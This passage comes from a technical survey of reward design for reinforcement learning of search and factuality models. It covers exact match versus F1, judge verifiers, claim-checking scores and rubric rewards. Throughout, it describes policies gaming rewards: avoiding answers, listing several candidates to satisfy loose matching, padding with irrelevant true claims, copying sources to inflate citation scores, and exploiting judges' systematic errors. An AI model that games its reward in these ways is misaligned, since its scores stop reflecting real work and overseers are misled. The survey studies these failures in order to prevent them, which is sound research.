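Training on F1 produced a lower average F1 than training on exact match, though the difference was only 0.002 at 3 billion parameters. The policy trained on F1 also wrote slightly longer answers, as one would expect if extra words sometimes earn credit. Over the first 250 steps, its average answer length was 2.85, compared with 2.42 for the policy trained on exact match.

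The main problem was *answer avoidance*. At certain points in training, the F1 score dropped sharply, and so did the share of rollouts that gave any answer. The answers that the policy did give stayed about as accurate as before. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward function, which gives a missing answer the same zero as a wrong one and so doesn't discourage the policy from stopping without an answer.

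This explanation seems incomplete, because exact match also gives zero to both a missing answer and a wrong one, yet it trained more stably. F1 should, if anything, encourage answering more, since many wrong answers share a word with the reference answer and so earn partial credit. A run rewarded by exact match also collapsed when the prompt required written reasoning, as the policy wrote more and more reasoning blocks.

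The remedy was a small charge for skipping a step:

$$R = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A rollout that searches but gives no answer now earns −0.1, while one that searches and gives a completely wrong answer earns 0. A rollout that neither searches nor answers earns −0.2. The penalty for not searching also reduces the reward for a correct answer from memory from 1 to 0.9. An "I don't know" written between the answer markers would presumably count as an answer and avoid the penalty for not answering, so this reward does not settle how to treat deliberate abstention.

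With both penalties, F1 overtook exact match by 0.024 at 3 billion parameters but by only 0.007 at 7 billion. At 7 billion, exact match still did better on two of the seven datasets, and the table gives no spread across seeds. The comparison does not include exact match with the same penalties, so the improvement may come more from the penalties than from F1.

Jayadas and colleagues (September 2026) then compared exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a floor as rewards, and found that exact match performed worst. The floor gives a reward of 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shares no word with the reference answer. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on questions from MuSiQue only, using GRPO with five rollouts per question. The table gives average exact match on seven datasets, using each run's best checkpoint up to step 180.

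| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token F1 with a floor of 0.1 | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

All nine runs improved greatly on the untrained model's 0.092, and exact match came last with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, a rule chosen in advance would come last all three times with probability (1/3)³, or about 3.7%. The chance that any of the three rules would do so is about 11%.

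The ranking holds only up to step 180, the last step that all nine runs reached. In the one seed that ran to about step 310, exact match recovered to 0.318, above the version with a floor (0.309) but below plain F1 (0.352). Jayadas and colleagues also chose each best checkpoint on the same questions they used for the reported score, which inflates every figure. They say that only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match at seed 44 is clearly larger than this inflation.

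### What could reconcile the results

In both of the detailed studies, the policy trained with the worse-performing reward often failed to give an answer. That reward was F1 in Xu and colleagues' study and exact match in Jayadas and colleagues' study. In the latter, on questions that need several facts, 22.8% of rollouts under exact match ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% under F1 and 5.0% under F1 with a floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match policy was the most accurate, at 0.386, compared with 0.378 and 0.341 for the other two policies. Those rollouts are a selected group, since a policy that abandons hard questions will look better on the rest. Even so, the choice of reward seems to have had more effect on whether the policy finished than on how well it answered.

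The 0.1 floor and the 0.1 penalty have almost the same effect, because each makes a completely wrong answer worth 0.1 more than no answer. F1 did well with the penalty in one study and with the floor in the other. Without either, F1 collapsed for Xu and colleagues but not at 0.8 billion parameters. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that neither model size nor the floor predicts the collapse, and its cause remains unexplained. Wan and colleagues tried a similar small reward for ending with an answer, in runs where a judge supplied the main reward, and saw almost no effect, possibly because their policy was not avoiding answers in the first place.

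The policy's initial success rate probably matters too. Early in the 0.8-billion-parameter runs, 4.5 to 4.8% of rollouts matched the reference answer exactly. If every question were equally hard, only 1 − 0.955⁵ ≈ 21% of groups of five would contain a match, and exact match would provide no signal on the other 79%. Questions differ in difficulty, so the actual share with a match was probably lower. Sixteen rollouts per question would raise the 21% to about 52%, so a larger group might have helped as much as partial credit did.

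A larger model, or one trained on easier questions, produces exact matches more often, so it loses less when only exact matches are rewarded. This fits Xu and colleagues' good result with exact match at 7 billion parameters, but not the R1-Searcher result at the same size. Jayadas and colleagues propose the same mechanism and found weaker gradients under exact match with every seed, as expected if the mechanism is right. They did not record how often all the rewards in a group were equal, which would have tested the mechanism directly.

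Another way to deal with rare success is to choose questions that the policy sometimes answers correctly. Wan and colleagues ran 256 rollouts on each candidate question before part of their training. They kept questions from the easier datasets if the policy answered them correctly 2.5% to 50% of the time, and questions from a harder dataset if it did so 2.5% to 10% of the time. This reduces the number of groups without a signal and doesn't reward any wrong answers, but running 256 rollouts per question takes a lot of computing.

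The studies also differ in algorithm, training data, prompt and length of training, so any of these could contribute. A fair test would be to train the same models with exact match and with F1, each with and without a penalty for missing answers, over several seeds. The evidence for penalising missing answers is stronger than the evidence for choosing F1 over exact match.

Training reward curves can't show which reward to choose, because each reward has its own scale. At seed 44 in the study by Jayadas and colleagues, F1 with a floor, which gives some reward to well-formed wrong answers, reached the highest training reward (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training (20.5%, against 21.9% for plain F1 and 21.6% for exact match).

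### Long answers under "exact match"

A fourth paper seems to give a different reason for preferring F1. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained policies to search by having another language model imitate the search engine. In preliminary runs with exact match as the reward, the policy often wrote excessively long answers to raise its chance of including the correct one. They called this reward hacking and switched to F1.

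Strict exact match could not have rewarded listing several candidate answers, because adding "Mozart, Haydn or" to a correct answer changes its reward from 1 to 0. Cover match would encourage it, because the longer answer still contains the correct one.

In their evaluation, Sun and colleagues count an answer as an exact match only if the normalised answer is identical to one of the normalised reference answers. They do not define the rule for their preliminary runs. The most likely explanation for the longer answers in those runs is that the reward accepted a reference answer anywhere in the response, but the answers could also have grown for a reason unrelated to the reward. Either way, the report is better evidence against cover match than against exact match. Anyone who reuses a reward called "exact match" should test it on a list of candidate answers before training.

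Sun and colleagues also retrained their main competitor, Search-R1, with F1 so that all the methods had the same reward. Their results therefore don't show how their method compares with Search-R1 trained with its original exact-match reward.

### What a judge adds

A judge can accept "Second" for "2" and also reject the composer's nephew, but no string rule in the first table can do both. Wan and colleagues tested whether using a judge helps training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 320 steps, letting it search the live web and read pages. They replaced the F1 reward with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, and changed nothing else. They measured accuracy with a larger judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks.

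The policy trained on the judge's verdicts did substantially better over three runs, though the paper only plots this gain and doesn't give a figure. Accuracy rose from 61.4% for the policy trained on F1 to 71.1% for the final system, but the final system also used a new training algorithm, better training questions and a way of recovering from errors at test time, so the improvement can't all be credited to the judge.

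GPT-5-Nano, a cheap model from OpenAI, worked about as well as a Gemini model as the training judge. Because a second Gemini model did the final scoring, this result makes it less likely that the policy had simply learned to exploit a quirk of the Gemini family. It does not rule out a quirk common to many language models. Wan and colleagues also inspected 100 of the larger judge's verdicts by hand and found "strong agreement", without giving a rate. Even if all 100 had been right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

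Careful question design can reduce the need for a judge during training. For *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images using web searches. They wanted concise, unambiguous answers that a rule could check, and they used exact string match for the accuracy part of the reward. They used GPT-4o as a judge only for evaluation. On that measure, the trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for an untrained model of the same size that had to search twice for every question. The trained model also made about a third fewer searches. This suggests that an exact-match reward can improve accuracy as measured by a judge, at least when the questions suit the rule. The results don't show whether rewards from GPT-4o would have worked better.

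Accuracy under a judge is hard to compare with accuracy under exact match. Xu and colleagues' copy of Search-R1 scored 45.1% on Natural Questions by exact match. Wan and colleagues measured 79.2% for Search-R1 on the same dataset with a judge, but they also gave it live web search and removed questions they considered faulty. Some of the gap must come from these changes, so it can't be used to estimate how many correct answers exact match rejects.

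### The cost of a judge

A string rule costs almost nothing to run, but a judge model has to be called for every rollout that gives an answer. Wan and colleagues trained for 320 steps with 64 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, so they needed up to 163,840 verdicts. Their training judge cost a fifth as much per call as their evaluation judge. GPT-5-Nano cost half as much as the training judge for input and the same for output. Their policy already called a Gemini model to summarise each web page it read, so the verdict added one short call to a rollout that might contain several long ones. The judge would be a larger share of the cost for a policy that searches a local copy of Wikipedia.

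### Errors that training can exploit

The smaller judge and the larger one agreed on 1,148 of the 1,176 answers (97.62%). Wan and colleagues examined the other 28 by hand and found that the smaller judge had wrongly accepted 4 and wrongly rejected 11, while the larger judge had wrongly rejected 13. The smaller judge was therefore wrong on at least 15 answers (1.3%). This count excludes any mistakes that both judges made, and models from one family may well share some.

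These figures come mostly from short factual answers, though the harder questions include some mathematics and science. Su and colleagues measured high agreement between two judges, partly on mathematics, but that agreement does not show how often either judge accepts wrong answers.

The effect of a judge's false positives on training depends on their rate and on how often the policy is right. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the policy answers half the questions correctly, about 1% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it answers only 1% correctly, as may happen on very hard questions, then out of 10,000 answers the judge rewards 100 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. About half of the rewarded answers are then wrong, even though the same error rate would look negligible on an easy test set.

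Systematic errors by the judge harm training more than random ones. Suppose the judge accepts nearly every answer written as a confident list of candidates, and such lists make up 1% of the wrong answers in a test set. The measured false positive rate is then about 1%. During training, if the judge accepts one list in a group of eight answers and rejects the other seven, the list gets an advantage of +2.65, and the update makes lists more likely. The policy can end up writing lists most of the time, which would push the judge's false positive rate well above 1%. Controlled experiments with noisy verifiers can test how much random error training tolerates.

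A designer can make such patterns harder for the policy to find. The judge should see only the question, the reference answer and the extracted final answer, so that the policy's reasoning cannot influence the verdict. A limit on answer length prevents long lists, and the designer can instruct the judge to reject any answer that names more than one candidate when the question asks for one.

A judge can't repair a faulty reference answer, so Wan and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to find ambiguous questions and incorrect or incomplete answers. This filtering removed 62% of the training questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of the discarded questions were probably sound, since the model can make mistakes.

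### Using a rule first and a judge second

A verifier can combine a string rule with a judge. It first checks for an exact match and accepts the answer if it finds one. It sends only the remaining answers to the judge. In the *Fidelio* example, "Ludwig van Beethoven" matches exactly, so only the other three answers go to the judge. This saves one call to the judge for every exact match and prevents the judge from rejecting an answer identical to the reference.

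The savings are small early in training, when few answers match. The arrangement also doesn't reduce the judge's false positives, because every wrong answer that fails the exact match still reaches the judge. Checking the judge's acceptances with a second judge would remove some of these false positives. If each judge independently accepted 1% of wrong answers, both would accept only 0.01%, but judges tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. For dates and numbers, a parser is the better second check, because it can compare the values directly and reject 2 June 1943 as a match for June 3, 1943 even if the judge accepted it.

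The first rule has to be strict, because cover match would accept the list of three composers before the judge saw it if it came first. Automatically rejecting answers that share no words with the reference would also be a mistake. It would reject "Second" for "2" and "Boycott" for "their nations boycotted games".

Another option is to use the judge before training. *A²Search* uses a language model to group equivalent answers into a list of aliases, and training then needs only exact match against the list. A person can inspect the list, and the policy has no judge to exploit during training. However, a correct answer still gets zero reward if its wording is not on the list, and the policy may find new ways to write an answer as training changes its style.

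## Scoring a long answer by checking its claims against retrieved evidence

A biography or a research report has no single reference answer, because two good ones can contain different facts. A verifier can instead split the response into *claims*, statements that it can check one at a time, and search for evidence on each. The reward then measures how well the evidence supports the claims rather than how closely the response matches a reference, so it depends on what the verifier finds. Most of the policies in this section generate answers without searching, so only the verifier retrieves evidence.

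### Splitting, searching, judging and counting

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out a procedure for evaluating models that others later turned into a training reward. A language model splits the response into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The verifier then retrieves passages for each one and judges whether they support it. If A is the set of claims in a response y, and C is the chosen source, the score is the share of claims that C supports:

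$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

This score measures precision, so it does not account for what the response leaves out. A model's average score covers only the prompts that the model answers.

SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, follow the same steps. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and it searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It also adds a rough measure of coverage. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the number of supported claims divided by an expected number K, with a maximum of 1. K is the median number of supported claims in models' responses on that subject. The final VeriScore is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

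Suppose a policy answers the question "Who was Thomas Baker?", about the invented mayor of Northwick, with four claims.

| Claim | True? | What the retrieved passages contain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was mayor throughout 1987 | yes | Council minutes that name him | supported |
| He was born in Northwick | no | An obituary that gives Leeds | contradicted |
| He studied law | yes | Nothing on the subject | no evidence |
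| He wrote a book about canals | no | Nothing on the subject | no evidence |

Half of the claims are true, but the score is 1/4 because the procedure treats a claim without evidence the same as a false one.

### What each step can get wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can change a claim's meaning or its weight in the score. When "He left office a year later" stands alone, it is unclear who left or when. A response with one true sentence and one false one scores 0.5 if each sentence counts as one claim, but 0.75 if the splitter cuts the true sentence into three claims.

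Retrieval causes the most troublesome errors, because a true claim may have no evidence in the source, or have evidence that the search misses. Suppose all 40 claims in a response are true, but the verifier finds evidence for only 32. The response scores 32/40, the same as if eight claims were false. A policy trained on this score would learn to prefer well-documented facts, even when it could state less familiar ones just as accurately. Retrieval can also return a page about a different person with the same name.

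The judge can then misread a good passage, for example by accepting minutes from March 1987 as proof that Baker was mayor all year. Finally, counting gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score by the same amount as a wrong middle name.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the procedure, lists three assumptions behind the score: all claims have equal weight, nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The Northwick records violate the last assumption because the minutes name Baker and the local history names Adams, so the verdict on Baker's time in office depends on which document the search returns.

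### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore as part of a reward for GRPO at Meta. They count the supported claims F and all the claims T in a response. The reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,[\text{better than the base model's answer}]$$

The bracket equals 1 if a judge finds the response better than one from the base model (the model before this training) and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

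The first term is precision, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero when a response has no claims. Precision alone rewards short answers, because a response with one true claim has the same precision as one with 50 true claims and is much easier to write without a mistake. The second term therefore rewards each supported claim, with each additional claim adding less than the one before.

These two terms don't measure whether the facts answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked the policy who Leon Wildes was. Its response described him as an immigration attorney, included a statement that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The response was detailed and accurate but mostly irrelevant. The third term counters this padding by comparing the response with the base model's answer to the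 same question.

Consider a response with 5 true claims out of 5 and another with 32 true claims out of 40, and assume that the verifier judges every claim correctly. Precision alone favours the short response, by 1.00 to 0.80. Meta's first term gives 5/6 ≈ 0.833 and 32/41 ≈ 0.780, so it also favours the short one, but by less. With natural logarithms, the detail term adds λ × 1.79 to the short response and λ × 3.50 to the long one. The long response therefore wins if

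$$\lambda > \frac{0.833 - 0.780}{3.50 - 1.79} \approx 0.03$$

The comparison with the base model can have the same effect. If μ is 0.1 and only the long response beats the base model's answer, the long response gets a reward of 0.880 even without the detail term, while the short one gets 0.833.

The weight λ also affects when adding a claim raises the expected reward. If 32 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, another claim must have more than a 78% chance of being supported when λ = 0, but only about 69% when λ = 0.1. More detail therefore tends to come with more unsupported claims.

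Checking claims was at first too slow for training. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per response because it did most of its work one step at a time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sent all the sentences to the claim extractor together, ran the searches at the same time, and judged the claims in parallel. This reduced the average to under five seconds, but the verifier needed 32 high-end GPUs, in addition to the 40 that trained and ran the policy.

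Training used four rollouts per prompt and started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had already been trained to write out its reasoning. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's response better than the base model's.

| λ (detail) | μ (comparison) | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
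| Base model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model uses λ = 0, so the main results come from a reward with no detail term. The comparison with the base model had the clearest effect, raising the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% while lowering precision by 1.6 points. Without that comparison, a small detail term increased both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the responses worse because the policy added true but less relevant statements.

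Training on the first term alone did not produce sparse answers here, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The 1 added to the denominator may have helped, since it limits a response with a single true claim to a score of 0.5. The evidence for sparse answers as a reward hack is weaker than the evidence for padding, at least with this form of precision.

The evaluation also used VeriScore, but with different extractor and verifier models, and used a stronger judge to measure the win rate. This makes it less likely that the policy had only learned the quirks of its training verifier. But nobody checked the responses by hand, so a fault in the VeriScore procedure could affect both the reward and the results.

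### Rewarding a response that the documents don't contradict

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) scores the whole response at once instead of counting claims. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if the retrieved documents contradict the response and 1 otherwise. The response about Baker gets 0 because the documents contradict the birthplace it gives. If the policy leaves out that sentence, the reward becomes 1, even though the response still includes the invented book about canals.

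The verifier checks responses against web pages saved before training. For each prompt, the researchers searched Google using the response stored in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models. They saved up to ten pages per prompt and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search selects eight passages from these pages for each rollout, and Qwen3-32B reads them together with the whole response. This processes two to four times as many responses in the same time as checking each claim separately.

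The saved pages probably cover what the stored response discussed. A rollout that takes a different direction may contain errors that none of the pages address, and it then receives a reward of 1. Suppose the pages have an independent 60% chance of exposing each false claim. A response with one false claim then passes 40% of the time, and one with three passes only 6%. Long responses full of errors therefore rarely pass, but a response with one invented detail on an obscure point often does.

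False alarms also lower the expected reward of long responses more than that of short ones. If the verifier wrongly flags 2% of true claims as contradicted, and these errors are independent, a response with 40 true claims passes with probability 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%, while one with 5 true claims passes about 90% of the time. The short response's expected reward is about twice as high, even though neither contains an error.

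This encourages the policy to write less. In one ablation with a KL coefficient of 0.001, which only weakly penalises departures from the original model, the policy wrote very short, uninformative responses. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion one, so the right value seems to depend on the model.

The table compares the binary reward with a claim-level reward computed by VeriScore. Hallucination rate is the share of claims in a response counted as wrong or unsupported in the evaluation. AlpacaEval uses a judge to measure general helpfulness.

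| Model and reward | Hallucination rate, Biography | Hallucination rate, WildHallucination | Average | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Claim-level reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 81.9% | 50.5% | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| Claim-level reward | 61.1% | 32.6% | 46.9% | 38.4 |
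| Binary reward | 46.5% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 43.0 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8% is for the Biography dataset alone, although the paper's introduction reports it for long responses in general. Over both datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model's figure fell from 61.9% to 37.5% (lower is better).

The evaluation checked whether evidence supported each claim, so it would have counted an invented claim as an error even if no document addressed it. The binary reward did well on this stricter test, which suggests that the policy had not just learned to make claims that no document addresses. On Biography, the average number of claims per response fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly cut incorrect claims. It also learned to say that it doesn't know, which this reward treats as correct.

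The comparison with the claim-level reward is less convincing. Chen, Asai and colleagues cite an earlier version of Meta's work as the model for this reward, but the version they describe measures only the share of correct claims, with no term for relevance. In Meta's own experiment, leaving out the relevance term reduced the win rate by about 11 points, so its absence could explain much of the fall on AlpacaEval. Chen, Asai and colleagues also say that they stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, yet the claim-level policy's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%. Either the rule didn't apply to that run or the score fell sharply between two checks.

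Luo and colleagues later trained five models with each reward, as baselines for their own method, and found much smaller effects. Average precision changed by between −2.0 and +2.4 points. On every model, the combined scores for precision and coverage differed by less than 0.7 points between the two rewards. For Qwen3-8B on Biography, precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6% after training with the binary reward, whereas Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a rise from about 24% to 54%.

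The rerun makes the large gains less certain, and it does not support the idea that one verdict per response works much better than a score over claims. It does not refute the earlier results, because Luo and colleagues give few details of how they trained these baselines and had little reason to tune them carefully. They also used GPT-5 to check the claims.

### Doing the search before training

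Searching for evidence on every rollout is expensive, and a web search service can be slow or limit the number of requests. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Baidu, moves this work to a preparation stage. Its method, KLCF, first asks the untrained model each question eight times and extracts all the claims from its responses. A verifier then compares each claim with Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

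Removing duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims leaves a checklist of facts for that question. The supported and refuted claims from all the questions also serve as training data for a small model that scores a claim's truthfulness between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

During reinforcement learning, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the response, contradicted by it, or missing. The reward combines three quantities:

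- recall, the share of checklist items with which the response is consistent
- precision on the checklist, the consistent items divided by the consistent and contradicted ones
- truthfulness, the average score that the small model gives to the claims in the response

The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format. Unlike FActScore, the checklist specifies facts that a good answer should contain. A response about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law would miss most of the items about him, so it would lose reward even if it was accurate.

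The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on the FActScore, LongWiki and LongFact test sets. The win rate compares each trained model's responses with the untrained model's.

| Training reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
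| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |

Training on FActScore raised precision and reduced recall on LongWiki, as expected from a reward that ignores omissions. The truthfulness model alone had the same effect, but stronger. The checklist alone prevented the loss of recall but did little for precision, because it doesn't penalise false claims about things outside the list. The combination did well on both, although Li and colleagues seem to have picked its weights using these same test scores.

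The advantage was less clear when training started from a model that had already learned to reason. Training that model on FActScore gave a score of 57.6%, compared with 55.7% for KLCF. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised its LongWiki recall from 0.472 to 0.616 but lowered its score to 53.9%. KLCF had higher recall (0.663) and a higher win rate than either version.

With parallel processing, computing the KLCF reward took 2.0 seconds per response, compared with 10.6 seconds for FActScore and 10.9 for VeriScore. The preparation took 20 hours, but later training runs can reuse its results.

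The checklist can contain only facts that the untrained model mentioned in eight attempts, so a correct fact missing from those attempts adds nothing to the recall score. The truthfulness model judges new claims from patterns in old ones, and because it is a learned reward model, the policy may find ways to exploit it. As the policy changes, its claims may also become less like the ones the truthfulness model was trained on, so someone should occasionally check that model's scores against retrieved evidence.

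### Rubrics written from search results

Besides making true claims, a research report should cover the important points and address the question. A *rubric* lists such requirements for one question, each with a weight, and a judge scores the response on every item. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that searches the web and scientific papers before writing a report with citations.

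For rubric items with weights w and judge's scores s, the rubric reward is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

The judge gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1. An item with a negative weight describes something the response should not do. Suppose a rubric has three positive items with weights 2, 1 and 1, and a negative item with weight −1 for copying. A report that fully meets the first item, half meets the second, misses the third and copies its sources scores (2 + 0.5 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.375. Without the copying, it would score 0.625.

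A language model that writes a rubric from memory may leave out recent findings or include errors. Shao and colleagues therefore searched the web with the question and gave the results to the model that wrote the rubric. To test this, they trained a model for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. Its average score over four benchmarks was 54.7 before this training, 54.8 after training with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written without search, and 56.7 with rubrics based on search results. The results support using search, but the gaps are small, and most of the improvement came from a single benchmark on scientific literature.

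The rubrics also change during training. At each step, a model reads the group's rollouts, including their search results, and adds new rubric items. Some reward useful information that the existing rubric doesn't mention. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the separate reward for citation accuracy, so the designer doesn't have to predict every hack.

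The number of items would otherwise keep growing, so the program removes an added item if every rollout in the group gets the same score on it, since such an item can't affect the advantages. Of the remaining added items, it keeps those on which scores vary most. This makes efficient use of the judge, but it can remove important items. If every rollout makes the same serious mistake, the program removes an added item that penalises it, because the scores on that item don't vary. The items from the initial search remain throughout training, which provides some protection.

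Updating the rubrics improved the average score by up to 2 points over keeping the initial ones. The full training raised the average on the four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, using 27,000 GPU hours for the final run. The method also worked with a weaker judge. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 with GPT-4.1 writing the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini judging, and 58.3 with Qwen3-8B doing both. The policy also started from Qwen3-8B, so copying a stronger model's judgement can't account for the whole gain.

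A judge using a rubric checks only what the rubric's items mention. If an item requires the report to state the approved dose of a drug, the judge can check the dose, but an invented trial result elsewhere in the report may not lower the score. The rubric also repeats mistakes from the pages it was based on. If the search returned only the local history of Northwick, the rubric could require a report to name Adams as mayor. Rubrics are therefore suited to scoring coverage and relevance, while checking each claim is better at catching unexpected errors. A designer who needs both can combine them, as KLCF does with its checklist and truthfulness model.

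### Support or contradiction

The difference between checking for support and checking for contradiction lies in the claims about which the documents contain nothing. Write J for the share of true claims that a check accepts minus the share of false claims that it accepts. Suppose the documents support a share a of the true claims and contradict a share b of the false ones, and the judge makes no errors. A support check accepts a of the true claims and none of the false ones. A contradiction check accepts all the true claims and 1 − b of the false ones. Therefore

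$$J_{\text{support}} = a, \qquad J_{\text{contradiction}} = 1 - (1-b) = b$$

Which check is better by this measure depends on whether the documents confirm true claims more often than they contradict false ones. For a fact with only one possible value, such as a birthplace, the same page does both. The obituary that gives Leeds as Baker's birthplace would support a correct claim and contradict any other. For a fact with many values, such as the books Baker wrote, a page may list them but is unlikely to state that he never wrote one about canals. A support check should usually separate true claims from false ones better for these facts, provided the true ones are well documented.

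Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, the documents support 56 of the true claims and contradict 8 of the 20 false ones. The remaining 36 claims, 24 true and 12 false, have no evidence either way. A support check rejects the 24 true ones, while a contradiction check accepts the 12 false ones. J is 0.7 for the support check and 0.4 for the contradiction check, but a designer who cares more about keeping unusual true details might still choose the contradiction check.

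The two checks also differ when a search fails. If the verifier finds nothing useful for one accurate rollout in a group, a support check scores it low and the update discourages it, while a contradiction check leaves its reward unchanged. But under a contradiction check, a failed search also helps a rollout that contains errors, because the verifier finds no evidence against them.

Another option is to leave out claims without evidence and divide the number of supported claims by the total number of supported and contradicted claims. In the example, this gives 56/64 = 0.875, which is close to the true share of 0.8. But this would be a risky reward, because the policy could raise its score by replacing claims that might be contradicted with claims that nobody can check. Li and colleagues leave out such claims only when preparing data for their truthfulness model, before a reward could push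 the policy to produce more of them.

An ablation by Chen, Asai and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They kept the claim-by-claim procedure but rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, rather than the share that the documents supported. The policy then produced true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. The change did not remove the incentive to pad, which a separate relevance check addresses more directly.

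## Rewarding citations and search steps

A verifier that searches for its own evidence can check whether a claim has support, but not how the policy arrived at it. A policy that searches leaves a record of its queries, the pages it read and the pages it cites. An outcome reward doesn't depend on that record, so a policy that answers correctly from memory, by guessing, or after checking only the last part of the question gets the same reward of 1 as a policy that worked through every step.

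Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined what policies learn under this arrangement. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with exact match as the reward and looked for three faults in the rollouts: answering without a search, repeating a query, and writing a malformed or meaningless query. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of rollouts had at least one fault. Those rollouts matched the reference answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the rest. The faults may not cause the whole gap, since a hard question makes both repeated queries and wrong answers more likely. Two-thirds of the rollouts that never retrieved the answer had none of the three faults.

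### Rewarding retrieval by itself

The simplest fix is to reward the search directly. Wang, Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if a reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, regardless of the policy's final answer. Exact match rose for about 50 training steps and then dropped abruptly, while retrieval kept improving. This is a mild form of reward hacking, because the policy got better at the retrieval it was rewarded for but had no incentive to answer well.

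They therefore stopped this stage just before the drop and continued training with exact match. With this two-stage training, the 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 0.363 over seven datasets, compared with 0.350 for a single reward that weighted retrieval and exact match equally, and 0.336 for exact match alone. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 0.418, compared with 0.396 for exact match alone. Deducting 0.2 for faulty searches in the first stage lowered the smaller policy's average to 0.347.

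This kind of retrieval reward takes little compute, but it only checks whether a string appears. In the mayor example, retrieving a page about a different Thomas Baker would earn the reward.

### Following a chain of citations

*Chaining the Evidence* checks the evidence more closely and ties the credit for it to the answer. Its method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), relies on the structure of multi-hop questions. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-hop statements, with placeholders for the entities that the policy has to find. Take the question "Who, on 1 March 1987, was mayor of the town where the architect of a copper-roofed concert hall that opened in 1964 was born?" It could give five statements, in which E0 is the final answer:

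1. E3 is a concert hall with a copper roof.
2. E3 opened in 1964.
3. E2 designed E3.
4. E2 was born in E1.
5. E0 was mayor of E1 on 1 March 1987.

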